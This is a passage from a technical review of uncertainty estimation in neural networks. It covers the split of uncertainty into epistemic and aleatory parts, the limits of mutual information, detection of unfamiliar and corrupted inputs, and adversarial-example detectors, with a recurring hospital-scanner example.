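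Pretraining made the two estimates harder to separate. De Jong and colleagues took one network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned three copies of it on CIFAR-10. The copies hardly disagreed, as expected of networks that share most of their training. Each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the source of uncertainty it was not supposed to measure, and the error was 0.545, worse than using predictive entropy for both estimates. De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining also affected the results of Mucsányi and colleagues, who started from pretrained networks on ImageNet. Pretraining can't fully explain those results, because the CIFAR-10 networks in that benchmark were trained from scratch and mostly had even higher correlations.

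All these figures are averages over a test set. An estimate can respond correctly on average and still be wrong about a particular scan. De Jong and colleagues say that testing this would require changing the uncertainty of individual inputs.

### Questions with several right answers

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, came closer to such a test by comparing the score for each input with the error of that prediction. They worked with language models that answer questions. If $p^*$ is the true distribution of answers and $\bar p$ is the averaged prediction, they define the true epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence

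$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \bar p) = \sum_c p^*_c \log \frac{p^*_c}{\bar p_c}$$

When a question has only one right answer, this reduces to $-\log$ of the averaged probability that the models gave to it. High mutual information then guarantees a sizeable error. In the ensemble where half the networks give "tumour" 99% and the other half give it 1%, the mutual information is 0.637 nats. Predictive entropy must be at least as high, so neither of the two possible answers can have an averaged probability above about two thirds, and the error is at least 0.4 nats whichever answer is right. Low mutual information doesn't guarantee a small error, but if the models are accurate on average, they can't make confident mistakes very often.

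Both arguments fail when more than one answer can be right. Suppose that half of the patients with a certain shadow have a tumour. The same divided ensemble averages 50%, which is correct, so its error is zero even though its mutual information is close to the maximum. If every network had assigned "no tumour" a probability of 99%, mutual information would be zero and the error would be 1.61 nats.

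The first of these cases is less damaging than the second. Each network in the divided ensemble is badly wrong, and the average is right only because the errors cancel. A researcher who uses "epistemic" for doubt about which model is correct would say that the ensemble still has plenty to learn and that mutual information should be high. Tomov and colleagues use the word for the error of the averaged prediction, so high mutual information is a failure under their definition. The second case is a failure under both definitions.

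Measuring how often such failures happen requires questions with known answer distributions. Two datasets, MAQA* with 468 questions and AmbigQA* with 2,553, were built for this purpose from existing collections of ambiguous questions. Each answer's probability is assumed to be proportional to how often Wikipedia mentions it together with the subject of the question. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the assumed true probabilities are 35%, 36% and 29%.

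The ensemble consisted of three language models from different companies, each with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers measured how often, of two questions, the one with the higher mutual information also had the larger true error, a version of AUROC for continuous quantities. The result was 0.85 to 0.87 on trivia questions with one answer, 0.58 to 0.60 on AmbigQA*, and 0.50 to 0.51 on MAQA*, which is no better than guessing. Other kinds of score failed too. Semantic entropy, which measures how much one model's answers vary in meaning, fell from 0.73–0.91 on trivia to 0.52–0.59 on MAQA*. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores were worse than guessing, so a higher score tended to go with a smaller error.

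The way error is measured may account for part of this collapse. A model that always answers "oxygen" to the question about the fire triangle is correct every time, and few people would call it ignorant. Tomov and colleagues would still assign it a large error because it gives almost no probability to heat or fuel. They checked their counts against other collections of text and got similar distributions, but they concede that nobody has shown that a language model would match these frequencies even with unlimited data.

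This objection is weaker in the hospital example. The share of patients with a given kind of shadow who have a tumour is a fact about patients, and a classifier that gets it wrong lacks information that matters. The mathematical argument therefore applies to scans too, although the experiment doesn't show how often an image classifier would have the problem.

### Mutual information as a forecast

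Someone who wants the reducible part of an uncertainty is asking how far it would fall with unlimited data. If $p_n$ is the prediction after $n$ training examples, the answer is

$$H(p_n) - H(p_\infty)$$

Nobody can compute in advance how much uncertainty will remain after a model is trained on more data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) points out that expected entropy only estimates this by averaging over the models that seem plausible now. Mutual information is therefore an estimate of how much the uncertainty will fall, and it can be wrong.

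Mutual information forecasts how much predictive entropy further data will remove, but the forecast can be far off for a particular coin. Suppose somebody who knows nothing about a coin's bias tosses it once and gets heads. The chance of heads on the next toss is now two thirds, the predictive entropy is 0.637 nats, and the mutual information is 0.137 nats. If the coin has two heads, further tosses will remove all 0.637 nats, nearly five times the forecast. If it is fair, further tosses will raise the entropy to 0.693 nats, making the person more uncertain about the next toss. The forecast is correct only as an average over all the biases the person considers possible.

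Bickford Smith and colleagues measured this error in two simple models, one for discrete data and one for continuous data, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. The estimate could be far off with few observations and improved with more. The error came from the shortage of data, which left the models unable to simulate future observations accurately. It could not have come from a poor approximation or a wrong assumption, because the calculations were exact and the models had the right form. A warning signal based on this estimate can therefore be inaccurate when data are scarce, which is one of the conditions it is meant to reveal.

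In results from two earlier studies, assuming that more data could remove *all* of the predictive entropy would have been more accurate than using mutual information to estimate how much it could remove. Yet when Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the two measures for choosing training examples, mutual information worked better. This is puzzling, because the more accurate estimate should also be the better way to choose examples.

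Their explanation is that mutual information was originally meant to estimate how much a learner will find out about the model's parameters from the next label. In their two exact models, it did this more accurately than it forecast the effect of unlimited data. A learner that picks one example at a time needs only the estimate for the next label. They don't claim this holds everywhere, but it explains how a poor measure of reducible uncertainty can work well for choosing which of a hospital's scans to label next.

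### Is the distinction itself at fault?

These experiments show that the estimates are often poor. Some researchers make the stronger claim that the distinction itself is unsound, but that requires a different kind of evidence, because estimates can be poor even when the distinction is sound.

Bickford Smith and colleagues make the stronger claim that two words are too few. They argue that machine-learning researchers need names for at least four things: how uncertain a prediction is, how far data would reduce that uncertainty, how accurate the model is, and how much the outcomes vary. Researchers have used "aleatory", for example, to mean the entropy of the training labels, the entropy of the test labels, the expected entropy of the model's predictions, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited training. These four entropies are equal only in special cases.

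Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) find in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* that popular definitions of epistemic and aleatory uncertainty directly contradict each other. They would replace the two categories with a spectrum of uncertainties suited to particular tasks. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, they argue that the two categories are too limited for chatbots that converse with users. For instance, a chatbot can ask what the user meant, which makes otherwise irreducible ambiguity in the question reducible.

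Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more data can remove, and it is usually measured by mutual information. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that this definition and measure can contradict each other. Young constructs a case in which all of the uncertainty is epistemic as measured by mutual information, yet no amount of training data reduces it.

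Suppose, for example, that every tumour in the hospital's training scans is both dark and rough-edged, and that healthy tissue is neither. Half of the networks learn to identify tumours by darkness and the other half by rough edges, and all of them classify these scans correctly. If a new scan shows a dark, smooth patch, the first half will classify it as a tumour and the second half as healthy, so mutual information will be close to its maximum. A few scans of dark, smooth patches with known diagnoses would resolve the disagreement, but another million scans from the old source wouldn't, because the two features always occur together there.

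Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how one gets information, and divides epistemic uncertainty into the kind that more samples would reduce and the kind that requires a different way of getting information. Risk analysts had reached much the same view when they let the question being asked determine whether uncertainty about a cracked weld was epistemic or aleatory. Young still keeps the aleatory category, but this view is a reason to specify *which* data would reduce an uncertainty.

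Yusuf Sale and colleagues defend the distinction most directly, in a 2026 paper whose title describes it as "meaningful and indispensable" for machine learning. They attribute the problems to the limits of current mathematical frameworks, according to Alamri, Caprio and Brown's *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026).

Alamri and colleagues offer a partial defence of their own. They argue that the many competing formulas result from different choices of loss function and don't contradict one another. A squared loss leads to variances and a logarithmic loss leads to entropies. They score the truth $p^*$ against outcomes drawn from the model's own predictions, which penalises a model for expecting things that rarely happen. With a logarithmic loss, the result for $M$ networks is

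$$-\sum_c \bar p_c \log p^*_c = \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p^*) + I + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

The first term is a bias, the gap between the averaged prediction and the truth, which nobody can compute without knowing the truth. The last two terms are mutual information, written $I$, and expected entropy.

The equation shows what the two familiar terms leave out, but it does less to justify calling them "epistemic" and "aleatory". Its left side depends only on the averaged prediction. Subtracting the bias leaves predictive entropy, which the formula splits by the same algebra as before. The derivation does not require the two parts to respond to separate causes, and in trained networks they often do not.

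Alamri and colleagues also treat bias as a matter of checking a model against reality rather than as a kind of uncertainty. On that view, epistemic estimates are not failing when they miss bias. They missed it in the experiments of Jiménez and colleagues, and again in 2026 when Wizgall and colleagues used real inputs with artificial targets, for which they could calculate the correct uncertainties. The dispute is largely about terminology, since a hospital whose networks share a mistake needs to find out about it whatever the mistake is called.

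Researchers often judge a score for epistemic uncertainty by whether it detects unfamiliar inputs or picks useful training examples. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show that the best possible strategies for these tasks differ from the scores in common use. A score could therefore fail such a test even if it measures epistemic uncertainty well, or pass for some other reason.

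### Estimating the two parts separately

The formula computes both estimates from the same predictions, so an error in those predictions can affect both. Several attempts to fix this use a separate source of information for each estimate. The pair of scores with a correlation of 0.15 is one example, and Mucsányi and colleagues consider such combinations promising.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes a way to measure a question's ambiguity separately from a language model's ignorance. A question such as "Who won the championship in 2024?" is ambiguous because there are many championships. Variation in a model's answers can reflect both this ambiguity and the model's ignorance of sport. The proposed method instead uses the plausible interpretations of the question and generates no answers. This improved the detection of ambiguous questions and took much less computation. The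 method can't help with the kind of ambiguity that Tomov and colleagues studied, where the question is clear and several answers are right.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that mutual information performed very poorly, especially on AmbigQA, the dataset Tomov and colleagues used to build one of their test sets. The paper adds a separate classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous, so that the system can interpret the uncertainty scores differently in each case. This improved error prediction for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

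Disagreement can be useful even when the two estimates don't separate fully. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pooled several datasets to imitate a mix of tasks, and compared an aleatory score with a measure of disagreement between language models. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatory scores, where the model seemed surest, disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference shrank as the aleatory score rose, so in this experiment disagreement was most informative about confident mistakes, which the aleatory score alone would not reveal.

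## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and ordinary mistakes

A hospital that only wants a warning needs a score that ranks bad inputs above good ones, even if the score doesn't separate ignorance from randomness. Mutual information has alternatives that take less computation. The simplest is softmax confidence, the highest probability in one network's output, where a low value is the warning. Predictive entropy uses the same set of predictions as mutual information but omits the subtraction. Distance and density scores ignore the predicted probabilities and compare the input with the training data.

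### Photographs from outside the training classes

Disagreement between networks is often used to detect unfamiliar inputs. The usual argument is that training data constrain the networks less on inputs far from the data, so their predictions should differ more on those inputs. Researchers tend to illustrate this with small artificial problems. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested it on photographs. They trained five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 200 of ImageNet's classes. The unfamiliar images came from nine collections that shared no classes with the training set, including wildlife, textures, colonoscopy frames and random noise.

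Besides AUROC, they reported an error rate at a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to correctly identify 95% of one group of images, either the familiar or the unfamiliar ones, and the error rate is the percentage of the other group that is misidentified.

| Score | AUROC, nine collections | Error rate, nine collections | AUROC, wildlife | Error rate, wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, one network | 0.845 | 66.6% | 0.884 | 60.8% |
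| Entropy, one network | 0.860 | 62.1% | 0.896 | 59.2% |
| Energy, one network | 0.886 | 47.7% | 0.908 | 46.2% |
| Predictive entropy, five networks | 0.882 | 58.0% | 0.911 | 57.2% |
| Expected entropy, five networks | 0.881 | 57.5% | 0.917 | 52.3% |
| Mutual information, five networks | 0.835 | 78.8% | 0.820 | 90.1% |
| Average energy, five networks | 0.902 | 43.4% | 0.924 | 40.1% |

Mutual information had the lowest average AUROC in the table. It did worse than the softmax confidence of a single network, although it takes five times as much training. On the wildlife photographs, its error rate was 31 percentage points higher than that of a single network's entropy.

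The best score was energy, which is calculated from the raw scores $v_c$ before softmax:

$$-\log \sum_c e^{v_c}$$

Raw scores of 4.6 and 0 give the same softmax output as raw scores of 14.6 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but their energies are −4.6 and −14.6. Energy therefore reflects the overall size of the raw scores, which is useful if unfamiliar images produce small ones.

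### Unsure networks can't disagree much

Xia and Bouganis found that the individual networks were unsure about most of the unfamiliar images. This makes expected entropy a good detector, but it limits how high mutual information can be, since mutual information is high only when networks confidently disagree. A hypothetical example with five networks and two classes shows how this can reverse a ranking.

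| Image | Probability of the first class | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one network hesitates | Four at 99%, one at 70% | 0.248 | 0.167 | 0.081 |
| Unfamiliar, all networks unsure | Three at 60%, two at 40% | 0.692 | 0.673 | 0.019 |
| Unfamiliar, all networks confident | Three at 99%, two at 1% | 0.674 | 0.056 | 0.618 |

All five networks choose the same class for the familiar image, yet its mutual information is four times that of the unfamiliar image in the second row. Both entropies are correctly higher for the unfamiliar image. For the image in the third row, mutual information gives the clearest warning, and expected entropy is lower than for the familiar image.

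The third row resembles ImageNet-O, the one collection where mutual information did best. Its makers selected unfamiliar images that a trained ResNet had classified with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each of the five networks was also confident about these images, which allowed the networks to disagree. The selection also puts the competing scores at a disadvantage, because the images were chosen for having misleadingly high softmax confidence. A single network's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.755 on ImageNet-O, compared with 0.845 across all nine collections. Xia and Bouganis cite a similar case in machine translation, where a model sometimes confidently copies an unfamiliar text instead of translating it, and measures of disagreement catch the error.

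To test whether disagreement adds anything to expected entropy, Xia and Bouganis compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same expected entropy. Mutual information, which measures disagreement, had much the same distribution for both, though it was slightly higher for textures. This explains why predictive entropy, the sum of expected entropy and mutual information, did hardly better than expected entropy alone.

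Five networks detected unfamiliar images better than one, even though disagreement among them is a poor signal. According to the researchers, each network is an imperfect detector and different networks miss different images, so averaging their entropies cancels some of the errors. Averaging raised AUROC from 0.860 to 0.881.

### Distance from the training data

Mutual information uses only the probabilities that the networks give to the labels, so it leaves out how plausible the input itself is. Distance methods address this directly. They use the network's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts an image before assigning a class. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, describe the main versions. The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the $k$ closest images in a stored set. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance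 to the nearest class average. If $f(x)$ is the representation of the image, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations within classes, the score is

$$\min_c\; (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little. For uncorrelated features, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score if the feature has a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 if it has a standard deviation of 10. Density methods, which are closely related, fit a probability distribution to the representations and flag images whose representations have low probability density.

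Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz warn that these scores inherit a weakness from the classifier. Training encourages a network to discard information that doesn't help it tell the classes apart, and that may be the information that would reveal an unfamiliar image. In their example, a classifier that had learned to tell cows from camels by colour alone could label a picture of a brown screwdriver as a cow.

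In their benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues tested such methods on an equal mix of ordinary ImageNet photographs and images with corruptions such as noise or blur, at the second of five severity levels. The Mahalanobis method came first. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a density method, came last with an AUROC of 0.675, although it also measures how typical an image's representation is.

The difference probably comes from tuning. The benchmark's Mahalanobis method combined distances from several layers of the network. Its weights were fitted to clean images and to images corrupted at the same severity as in the test. Ensembles did better than it at severity three, and at severities four and five it did worse than an ordinary single network. All the other methods improved more than it did as the corruption became stronger and easier to see. A hospital that could collect scans from the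 new machine in advance might benefit from this kind of tuning, but the advantage could disappear with the next machine.

DDU's last place conflicts with the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, who rate it and similar methods among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The two findings may concern different kinds of unfamiliarity. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most research in the field concerns new classes, while a smaller part concerns known classes whose appearance has changed. In a network's representation, a blurred dog may still lie close to other dogs, while an unknown animal would lie farther away. The third make of scanner changes the appearance of familiar diseases, so the corrupted photographs are the closer comparison for the hospital.

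Among the methods that produce several predictions, the shallow ensemble, one shared network with several output layers, detected corrupted images best. But Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to 14 ways of turning each method's predictions into a score and kept the best. When they used mutual information instead, the shallow ensemble's AUROC fell to about that of the single network.

That is a harsh test of mutual information, because output layers that share the rest of the network make similar predictions. On CIFAR-10, the average mutual information of a shallow ensemble was below 0.0005 nats, compared with 0.037 for a deep ensemble. But the result doesn't depend on the shallow ensemble alone, since expected entropy was almost always better than mutual information at detecting corrupted images across the methods tested on ImageNet. With Monte Carlo dropout, disagreement did about as well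 as the other scores under mild corruption and worse under severe corruption. This fits Xia and Bouganis's explanation if severe corruption lowers the confidence of each separate prediction.

### Ordinary mistakes

For mistakes on familiar images, the choice of method made little difference. Mucsányi and colleagues measured how well each uncertainty score ranked wrong predictions above right ones on ImageNet. Most methods were within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary single network, and recent methods did no better than deep ensembles or dropout. Two methods that train a network to output a second-order distribution directly did considerably better, but their classifiers were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10, most methods were within 0.02 AUROC of the single network, and the best reached 0.95.

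These figures again use the best score for each method, so they are weak evidence about mutual information itself. Measures of disagreement were among the worst scores at finding mistakes for deep ensembles, but they did as well as the other scores for HET-XL, a method that adds learned noise to the internal representation.

We should expect a score that ignores ambiguity to miss many mistakes. Suppose the hospital runs five networks on 1,000 scans from its old machines. In 100 scans, an ambiguous shadow leads every network to give "tumour" a 50% probability, and the final diagnosis is wrong in 50 of them. On 880 clear scans, all five networks are 99% confident in the right diagnosis. On the other 20, three networks are 99% confident in the wrong diagnosis and two are 99% confident in the right one.

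Mutual information is high for the last 20 scans and zero for the rest, as intended. But its AUROC for detecting the 70 mistakes is only 0.64, because the 50 wrong diagnoses of ambiguous scans score zero, the same as every correct diagnosis. Predictive entropy is high for both the last 20 scans and the ambiguous ones, and its AUROC is 0.97.

In the benchmark, though, mutual information also tended to be higher for images that people found ambiguous, which probably helps it detect mistakes. Making it a purer measure of the model's ignorance could therefore make it worse at detecting them.

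Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. A system that sets aside its most doubtful predictions should rank them by expected loss, which includes both kinds of uncertainty. The best formula depends on how the user counts losses. If every wrong label costs the same, the natural score is one minus the highest averaged probability:

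$$1 - \max_c \bar p_c$$

This is the ensemble's softmax confidence, and it can rank predictions differently from predictive entropy. If the probabilities are accurate, a prediction of 50% for each of two classes has a 50% chance of being wrong and an entropy of 0.693. A prediction of 60% for one class and 10% for each of four others has only a 40% chance of being wrong, but its entropy is 1.228. The entropy is higher because the probability is spread over more classes, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the chosen label is right.

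### Where mutual information wins

Hofman and colleagues also report that mutual information was the best measure in their tests of detecting unfamiliar inputs. An earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, compared it on CIFAR-10 with other measures of epistemic uncertainty, including the variance of the predicted probabilities and a measure that ignores differences in confidence and is zero whenever every network favours the same class. The result is therefore better evidence about how to measure disagreement between networks than about whether disagreement works better than predictive entropy.

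Christensen and colleagues compared the two parts of the entropy formula, expected entropy and mutual information, in their tests with left-out classes. Expected entropy often detected those classes better. Adding networks to the ensemble improved detection with both scores but had no clear effect on which one did better.

*MIRA* (2026), a paper on adapting classifiers to new data while they are in use, reports a more direct success. It estimates mutual information from how much a model's predictions change when random noise is added to the part that assigns classes. For CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, the noise is added to the numerical descriptions of the classes. In tests on corrupted versions of three image collections, among batches of images with similar predictive entropy, those with higher mutual information tended to have lower accuracy. Mutual information therefore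 provided information about accuracy that predictive entropy did not.

At a fixed predictive entropy, higher mutual information means lower expected entropy, so the separate predictions are more confident but conflict more. ImageNet-O and the copied translations also involved misplaced confidence. So did the language-model experiment in which disagreement was most informative about the answers with the lowest aleatory scores. CIFAR-10 classifiers are usually confident as well, which may have improved mutual information's results in Hofman and colleagues' tests.

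These cases suggest using mutual information as a second check on predictions that other scores would accept. They give weaker support for using it alone. *MIRA* measured the accuracy of whole batches, but the hospital has to judge one scan at a time.

### Large models and medical images

For mutual information to work as a warning signal, networks must be confident and able to disagree. Large pretrained classifiers may be confident enough, but copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model hardly disagree. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) compared pretrained vision models layer by layer and found that those trained on labelled classes had low entropy in their later layers, a sign of overconfidence. Entropy varied more across the layers of models such as CLIP. The paper instead improved detection by combining information from a moderate number of layers, though adding more layers sometimes made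 it worse.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that larger models or better estimates of epistemic uncertainty can solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's uncertainty is about which label fits, and an image can be hard to label without being unfamiliar. Distance scores also measure something other than unfamiliarity, because an image can lie far from the training data in a network's representation and still come from a familiar source. They find that models trained to estimate how plausible an image is have fundamental limitations of their own.

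Medical studies give some support to uncertainty scores in general but rarely show that mutual information is the best choice. In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025), networks traced the outlines of tumours by classifying every pixel. On scans unlike the training data, the outlines became substantially less accurate, and both predictive entropy and mutual information rose, so either score would have given some warning.

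The share of uncertainty that counted as epistemic depended on how the predictions were generated. With dropout alone, mutual information averaged 0.002 and predictive entropy 0.009, so the epistemic share was 22%. With five networks, each run three times with dropout, the averages were 0.019 and 0.031, and the share was 61%. Separately trained networks seem to disagree in ways that dropout doesn't reproduce.

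*UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on medical imaging, trains a deep ensemble and shows that the ensemble's errors concentrate among cases with high predictive entropy. It treats unfamiliar inputs as a separate problem, which it tests with deliberately corrupted or transformed radiographs. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) uses Monte Carlo dropout on chest radiographs and finds that epistemic uncertainty adds useful information beyond the prediction itself. This is a weaker result than showing that it adds information beyond predictive entropy, which a hospital could compute from the same dropout runs.

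Even finding suitable test images can be difficult. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts brain MRI scans into four classes and uses the predictive entropy of 20 dropout runs to identify doubtful ones. The researchers also planned to test the score on unfamiliar images but had none. The hospital would have none either until the new scanner arrived, and it couldn't assume that the score would rise on that scanner's images. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that whether an estimate increases on data from a new source depends on the method, since most methods are calibrated only for data from the original source.

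### Unfamiliar is different from wrong

When an image belongs to none of the training classes, every label is wrong, so detecting that it is unfamiliar also detects an error. This was true of all nine collections that Xia and Bouganis used. Images from the new scanner and corrupted photographs still belong to the training classes, so a classifier can label them correctly. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, the single network labelled more than half of the images correctly at severity two, so even a perfect detector of corruption would have flagged more right answers than wrong ones.

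*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes two ways in which detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting mistakes. A detector of unfamiliar inputs will reject some images that the classifier would have labelled correctly, which makes the system less useful, and accept some familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, which makes it less safe.

Suppose the hospital processes 9,000 scans from its old machines, of which 1% are misdiagnosed, and 1,000 from the new one, of which 10% are misdiagnosed. A perfect detector of the new machine's scans would have an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar scans, but only 0.72 for detecting mistakes. It would stop 100 wrong diagnoses along with 900 right ones, and let through the 90 wrong diagnoses from the old machines.

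The Mahalanobis method was the best detector of moderately corrupted images but was poor at separating right from wrong predictions on ordinary ones. Scores that find mistakes can keep working on unfamiliar images. When Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet images more heavily, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for detecting mistakes stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy, so this robustness may depend on a large and varied training set.

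The same distinction can change which method wins a benchmark. Tests of unfamiliarity usually count every image from the original classes as good, even if the classifier mislabels it. Softmax confidence is often low for mislabeled images, and the tests count this as a false alarm. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared softmax confidence with another score, GradNorm. When all familiar images counted as good, the error rate of softmax confidence at a fixed threshold was 27.54 percentage points higher than GradNorm's. When only correctly classified ones counted as good, it was 16.55 points lower. The second count suits the hospital better because a warning about a wrong diagnosis is useful whichever machine made the scan.

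## Detecting adversarial inputs

A new scanner changes the images for reasons unrelated to the hospital's warning score, but an attacker may know which score the hospital uses and try to evade it.

### The off-manifold hypothesis

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and almost every combination of pixel values looks like static. The images that look like digits occupy a thin region of the space of possible images, which researchers call the manifold. One explanation of adversarial inputs is that the alteration pushes an image off the manifold, where the network is hardly constrained by its training data and may extrapolate to a confident wrong answer. If so, the altered image is an unfamiliar input, and mutual information should rise.

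Distance from the manifold is difficult to measure directly, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison is a poor guide to how alike two images look. Smith and Gal therefore proposed mutual information as a stand-in. They expected predictive entropy to work less well because it also rises for ambiguous images.

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, had already tested the idea on MNIST with ten dropout passes per image. As they altered the digits more, an ordinary network gave confident wrong labels, even to images that still looked like a 7, while the dropout networks became less certain. In a second test, they altered other digits to get the label 0. When a dropout network became confident of that label, the image had come to look like a zero, so the label was reasonable. Both results fit the hypothesis, but Li and Gal measured uncertainty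 with predictive entropy, which can't show whether the passes disagreed. They also point out that some attacks keep images near the manifold by changing them as little as possible.

### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal's larger test used their cats-and-dogs classifier, a ResNet with dropout in its retrained last layers, run 20 times on each image. A score had to distinguish photographs altered by one of three standard attacks from untouched photographs and photographs with random noise added. Because of the noisy photographs, a score that rose for any disturbance would not do well. The table gives the AUROC when the attacks could change each pixel by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

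| Attack | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Predictive entropy with the ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 0.728 | 0.071 | 0.929 |
| Momentum iterative | 0.657 | 0.048 | 0.952 |
| Fast gradient | 0.557 | 0.426 | 0.574 |

Entropy had an AUROC of 0.07, which means that in 93% of pairs of one attacked and one clean photograph, the attacked one had the lower entropy. A rule that flagged unusually low entropy would therefore have scored 0.93, well above the 0.73 for mutual information, although Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information gave a useful score.

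Predictive entropy can fall while mutual information rises, but only if expected entropy falls even further. The separate passes tended to be much more confident about attacked photographs than about the others, and they also disagreed somewhat more.

A low-entropy rule would still be fragile. The attacker influences how confident the wrong answer is, so one who knew the rule could evade it by aiming for ordinary confidence. Even if the attacker didn't know the rule, it would have reached only 0.57 on the fast gradient attack. It would also flag the hospital's clearest scans, which rightly have low entropy, and the hospital would still need a second alarm for high entropy to catch ordinary mistakes.

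The 0.73 figure is unreliable. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found several errors in the code. One made the noisy photographs nearly identical to each other, with very low mutual information, so they were easy to rank below the attacked ones. Another let the network use statistics of the whole batch it was processing. Clean, noisy and attacked images were processed in separate batches, so those statistics could reveal which kind a batch contained. A third made the attacks weaker than intended.

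When Feng and colleagues corrected the errors and discarded the most uncertain predictions first, accuracy on the rest stayed level or fell. Detection was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. They didn't report a corrected AUROC to compare with the earlier 0.73, but the experiment no longer supports using mutual information to detect attacks.

### Confident agreement on a wrong answer

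There is also a structural reason to expect trouble, since mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy and a confident wrong answer keeps both low.

Suppose an attacker alters a scan showing a tumour until all five of the hospital's networks assign 99% probability to "no tumour". Predictive entropy is 0.056 nats and mutual information is zero. On an unaltered scan, four networks assign 99% probability to the right answer and the fifth assigns 90%. Mutual information is then 0.018 nats, so ranking scans by mutual information makes the harmless scan look more suspicious than the altered one.

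Dropout passes can all give the same wrong answer even without an attacker. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a classifier that detects coughs in sound recordings, with 20 dropout passes per recording. Its predictive entropy averaged 0.451 for wrong predictions and 0.571 for right ones. Keeping only the least uncertain half of the predictions reduced accuracy by 17.8 percentage points, because many errors were stable from pass to pass. An attacker can search for such errors deliberately, for example in the high-confidence "holes" that Smith and Gal found in dropout's uncertainty map.

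### Attackers who know about the detector

A detector may face an attacker who doesn't know it exists or one who designs the attack to get past it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against both kinds of attacker. One detector ran the classifier 30 times with dropout and flagged an image if the variance of the class probabilities, summed over the classes, was too high. Smith and Gal later showed that this sum approximates mutual information.

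The dropout detector caught 96% of the images altered by simple attacks on MNIST and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. It caught 75% of the images from a stronger attack, and 95% when Carlini and Wagner used that attack on CIFAR-10. Attacks designed to evade the detector succeeded 98% of the time.

The detector still caught 60% of the images in the first attempt to evade it. Less persistent evaluators might have stopped there and reported that the defence worked. Secrecy also helps little, since on MNIST, attacks prepared on a separate network trained on different data still worked 90% of the time.

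Even so, this was the only one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner considered "not completely broken", because evading it required larger changes to the images. On MNIST the average change grew by about 80%, enough that people could begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10 it grew fivefold, but people still couldn't see it.

Smith and Gal accepted that dropout alone was not a convincing defence. They blamed its crude approximation of the posterior and expected better uncertainty estimates to make networks harder to fool. Feng and colleagues' experiments test this expectation. The researchers compared dropout with three other Bayesian methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but approximates the posterior closely. Half of the test images were clean and half had been attacked. The researchers averaged the accuracy of the remaining predictions as they discarded more and more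 of the uncertain ones. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that always discarded the clean images first 12.5%.

With dropout on CIFAR-10, the score was 77% under a weak attack and 23% under a stronger one, although the stronger attack was designed only to change the label, without regard to the uncertainty. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better than dropout under the same kind of attack, scoring 63% to dropout's 25% on MNIST and 48% to 32% on a similar collection of clothing images. A better posterior therefore seems to help, as Smith and Gal expected, but not enough to give a dependable warning. The researchers could run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only on a small network.

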